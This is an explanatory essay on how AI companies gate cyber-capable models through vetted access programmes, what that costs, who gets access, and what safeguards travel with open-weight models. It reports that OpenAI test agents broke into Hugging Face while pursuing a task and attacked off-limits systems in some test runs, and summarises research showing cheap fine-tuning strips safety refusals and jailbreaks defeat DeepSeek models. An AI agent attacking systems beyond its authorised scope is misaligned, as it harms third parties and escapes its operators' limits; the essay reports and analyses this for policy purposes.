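Anthropic's strongest model still comes in two versions with different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable blocks much of the cybersecurity and biology work that could help an attacker, so Anthropic can sell it to anyone. Mythos does more of that work, but only for users with vetted access, meaning Anthropic has checked their identity and purpose.

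Fable's restrictions have no close match in the car cases. A carmaker that sold side airbags as an extra left buyers of the cheap version less protected. The restrictions make Fable less useful to some buyers in order to protect the people those buyers might attack. But they can also leave defenders worse off, because breaking into a computer system and repairing it both start with finding a flaw. A hospital that cannot use Mythos may find the flaws in its systems later than a criminal does.

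### Who qualifies, and what it costs

Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2 as for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. Both cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). The restrictions on Fable have also loosened over time. When the first version came out in June 2026, a weaker model answered blocked questions, which came up in under 5% of sessions according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some of those questions were harmless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred riskier work in fields such as virology.

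Biomedical researchers apply for Mythos through a separate programme. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks and malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
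| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a government photo ID, a description of the work and sometimes a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks, control its staff's devices and use logins that resist phishing. An in-house team also needs proof of a security programme, such as a current certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. Small testing firms have an easier route, but they still need two testers with professional certifications and evidence of recent client work. For a small organisation,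 the paperwork and security controls are probably a bigger obstacle than the price of the tokens.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue is meant for everyday defence, where the filters were the main nuisance, and it makes almost no difference to these advanced requests.

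OpenAI released a stronger security model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that only a select group of Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, with the rest to follow within weeks. It costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a listing in a software directory. That is two and a half times the price of Mythos. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which was written for an earlier model.

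### Why check the person as well as the request?

A hospital's security tester and a thief can type the same request, so a filter that checks only the request has to block both or allow both. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask an AI company for help attacking a system, and 100 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone turns away 9,900 legitimate users. If the company instead vets applicants, and admits 60% of the legitimate users and 5% of the criminals, it helps 5,940 legitimate users and 5 criminals.

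That is far better than either simple rule, but it still turns away 3,960 legitimate users. These users are unlikely to be a random sample, because a bank can show certificates and a named testing team, while a rural clinic often has neither.

Vetting addresses a real danger. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, on the institute's hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median cost was $168, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, so a real company with alert staff would be harder to break into. A criminal could still afford to try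 many companies at that price.

Vetting users does not ensure that a model stays within its limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while pursuing a task. OpenAI then built a test that places easily attacked but off-limits systems around the assigned target. Riley reported that, without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits system in 5.51% of runs, compared with 0.07% for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI had been giving GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved customers since August.

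OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the safeguards on the public versions might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. It also acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

### Who got the tools first

The earliest users were mostly large or specialised organisations:

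| When, in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | About 150 organisations had Mythos Preview | Early participants included Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco |
| June | Mythos extended to critical infrastructure in 15 countries | About 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| September | – | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in Daybreak |
| October | Individuals could apply for Mythos | – |
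| November | – | A select group had GPT-6 Cyber |

The figures for Mythos come from TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) and Bellan's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*. The early names and the June figure for OpenAI come from VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* and CyberMaterial.

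The objection is right that big organisations get access first. An independent researcher waited about six months longer for a Mythos model than the first group did. Fable came out sooner, less than three months after the restricted preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), but it blocked much of the security work that researchers wanted Mythos for.

There is a good argument for starting with companies such as Cisco, which makes networking equipment that other organisations rely on. When Cisco fixes a flaw early, it protects its customers as well. The argument is weaker for an investment company, because securing its own systems mainly protects the company and its clients.

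Daybreak's 2,000 organisations and workspaces are also few compared with the number that need defending. The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems. Neither company breaks down its totals by organisation size or country income, so it is impossible to calculate how unequal access is.

To narrow the gap, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company aims to use up within six months. Water and electricity utilities, local governments, community banks and non-profits get priority. The sum is large even if OpenAI counts its own services at full price. However, applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. The programme started in the United States, and OpenAI later offered it to Ukraine's government and said it intended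 to include other partner countries. A poor country that is not a close American partner has no obvious way to join.

### Passing on the benefit without the model

People can benefit from a restricted model without using it. An early search with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped find a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google fixed. These updates protect everyone who installs them, whether they pay for AI, use it for free or don't use it.

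Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for giving people the model's results instead of access to the model. A security product can run Mythos in the background and show a hospital only a suggested repair, so nobody at the hospital can ask Mythos for an attack. Anthropic also lets approved security firms use Mythos for clients who see only the finished work. The company has promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

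This approach would best address the objection about unequal access, but it has two gaps. A fix helps only those who install it, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they cannot easily update. The approach also doesn't address flaws in an organisation's own software and settings. When Anthropic launched a tool in August that scans a customer's own code with Mythos, it was available only on the Enterprise plan.

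### What organisations outside the programmes face

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Vetting does not stop people from using open models, but it may help limit resale. Anthropic, for example, requires approved organisations to replace the keys that connect their software to its models at least every seven days.

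The NCSC also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This weakens the claim that small organisations are in danger mainly because they lack Mythos. Most would gain more from installing updates promptly and securing their logins than from access to Mythos. But Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that utilities and local governments have long lacked the money, staff and time for such work. Free access to a model that finds flaws is of limited use to a water company with too few technicians to fix them.

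Good security practice may also stop being enough. The network in the British test was already hardened, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in. After the results came out, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience. Anthropic says its restrictions are meant to give defenders time before similar models become widely available, and that time ends once anyone can download an equally capable model.

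### What comes with a downloaded model

When someone downloads an open-weight model, only the safeguards trained into it come along. Whoever runs the model has to supply the rest:

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's servers | The user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Yes, unless someone has removed it | Yes, unless someone has removed it |
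| Dangerous material left out of the training data | If the developer did this | The same | The same |
| Filters on questions and answers | Usually | Up to the host | Up to the user |
| Age checks and bans for misuse | Usually | Up to the host | None |
| Later safety improvements | Automatic | When the host updates | When the user downloads a new version |
| Who else could read the chats | The developer | The host | Nobody, if the model runs offline |

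Refusals are the weakest safeguard that comes with a downloadable model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that retraining an open Meta model for less than $200 removed nearly all its refusals. The developer cannot undo such a change or recall the downloaded copies.

Protection lasts longer when developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats before training a set of fairly small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question. The method is less suited to cybersecurity because a model that is good at writing software will learn a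 lot about how software fails.

### Does the cheapest AI have the fewest protections?

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. It passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo costs 10 cents, each passed task costs about $1.18 with Opus and 15 cents with Ergo. A company that can tell when Ergo has failed could try it first on every task and send the other 35% to Opus, paying an average of 45 cents a task instead of $1.

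Savings like these help explain why American companies are also adopting Chinese open models. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in a November 2026 report. They found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this use a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep its data away from the Chinese developer, but any weakness in the model itself remains.

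Some of those weaknesses have been large. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The test is more than a year old, and CAISI has an interest in American models doing well.

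Open weights alone cannot explain the 94% either. One of the American models in the wider evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open, so how carefully a developer trains its model probably matters a great deal. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which all release open models, did badly, but so did xAI, which sells access to its main models.

An open model isn't always the cheapest choice either. CAISI found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. People who only want to chat can use a free plan, which includes the developer's filters. The cheapest option has the fewest protections mainly when a business builds its own product on a model. The business's customers then go without those protections, and they usually cannot tell which model they are using.

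Such a business can add its own filters, but the cheaper the model, the larger their share of the total cost. A filter that adds 1% to the cost of running Opus would add 10% to the cost of running Ergo. That is still a small amount of money, but a small developer may not know that the download came without filters.

Privacy is the strongest argument for open models. Someone who runs one offline does not have to trust a company to delete their chats, and a court cannot order the developer to preserve chats it never received. A security team with confidential code may prefer this to Anthropic's vetted programme, which by default requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring. The user also keeps the same model if the developer raises its prices, changes its terms or withdraws the product. Defenders not admitted to the vetted programmes can use an open model immediately,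 without having to prove their credentials.

These advantages are real, but the best open models are too big for most people to run themselves. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters would fill 500 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Most people who use a model that size will do so on another company's servers, where their privacy again depends on that company's terms.
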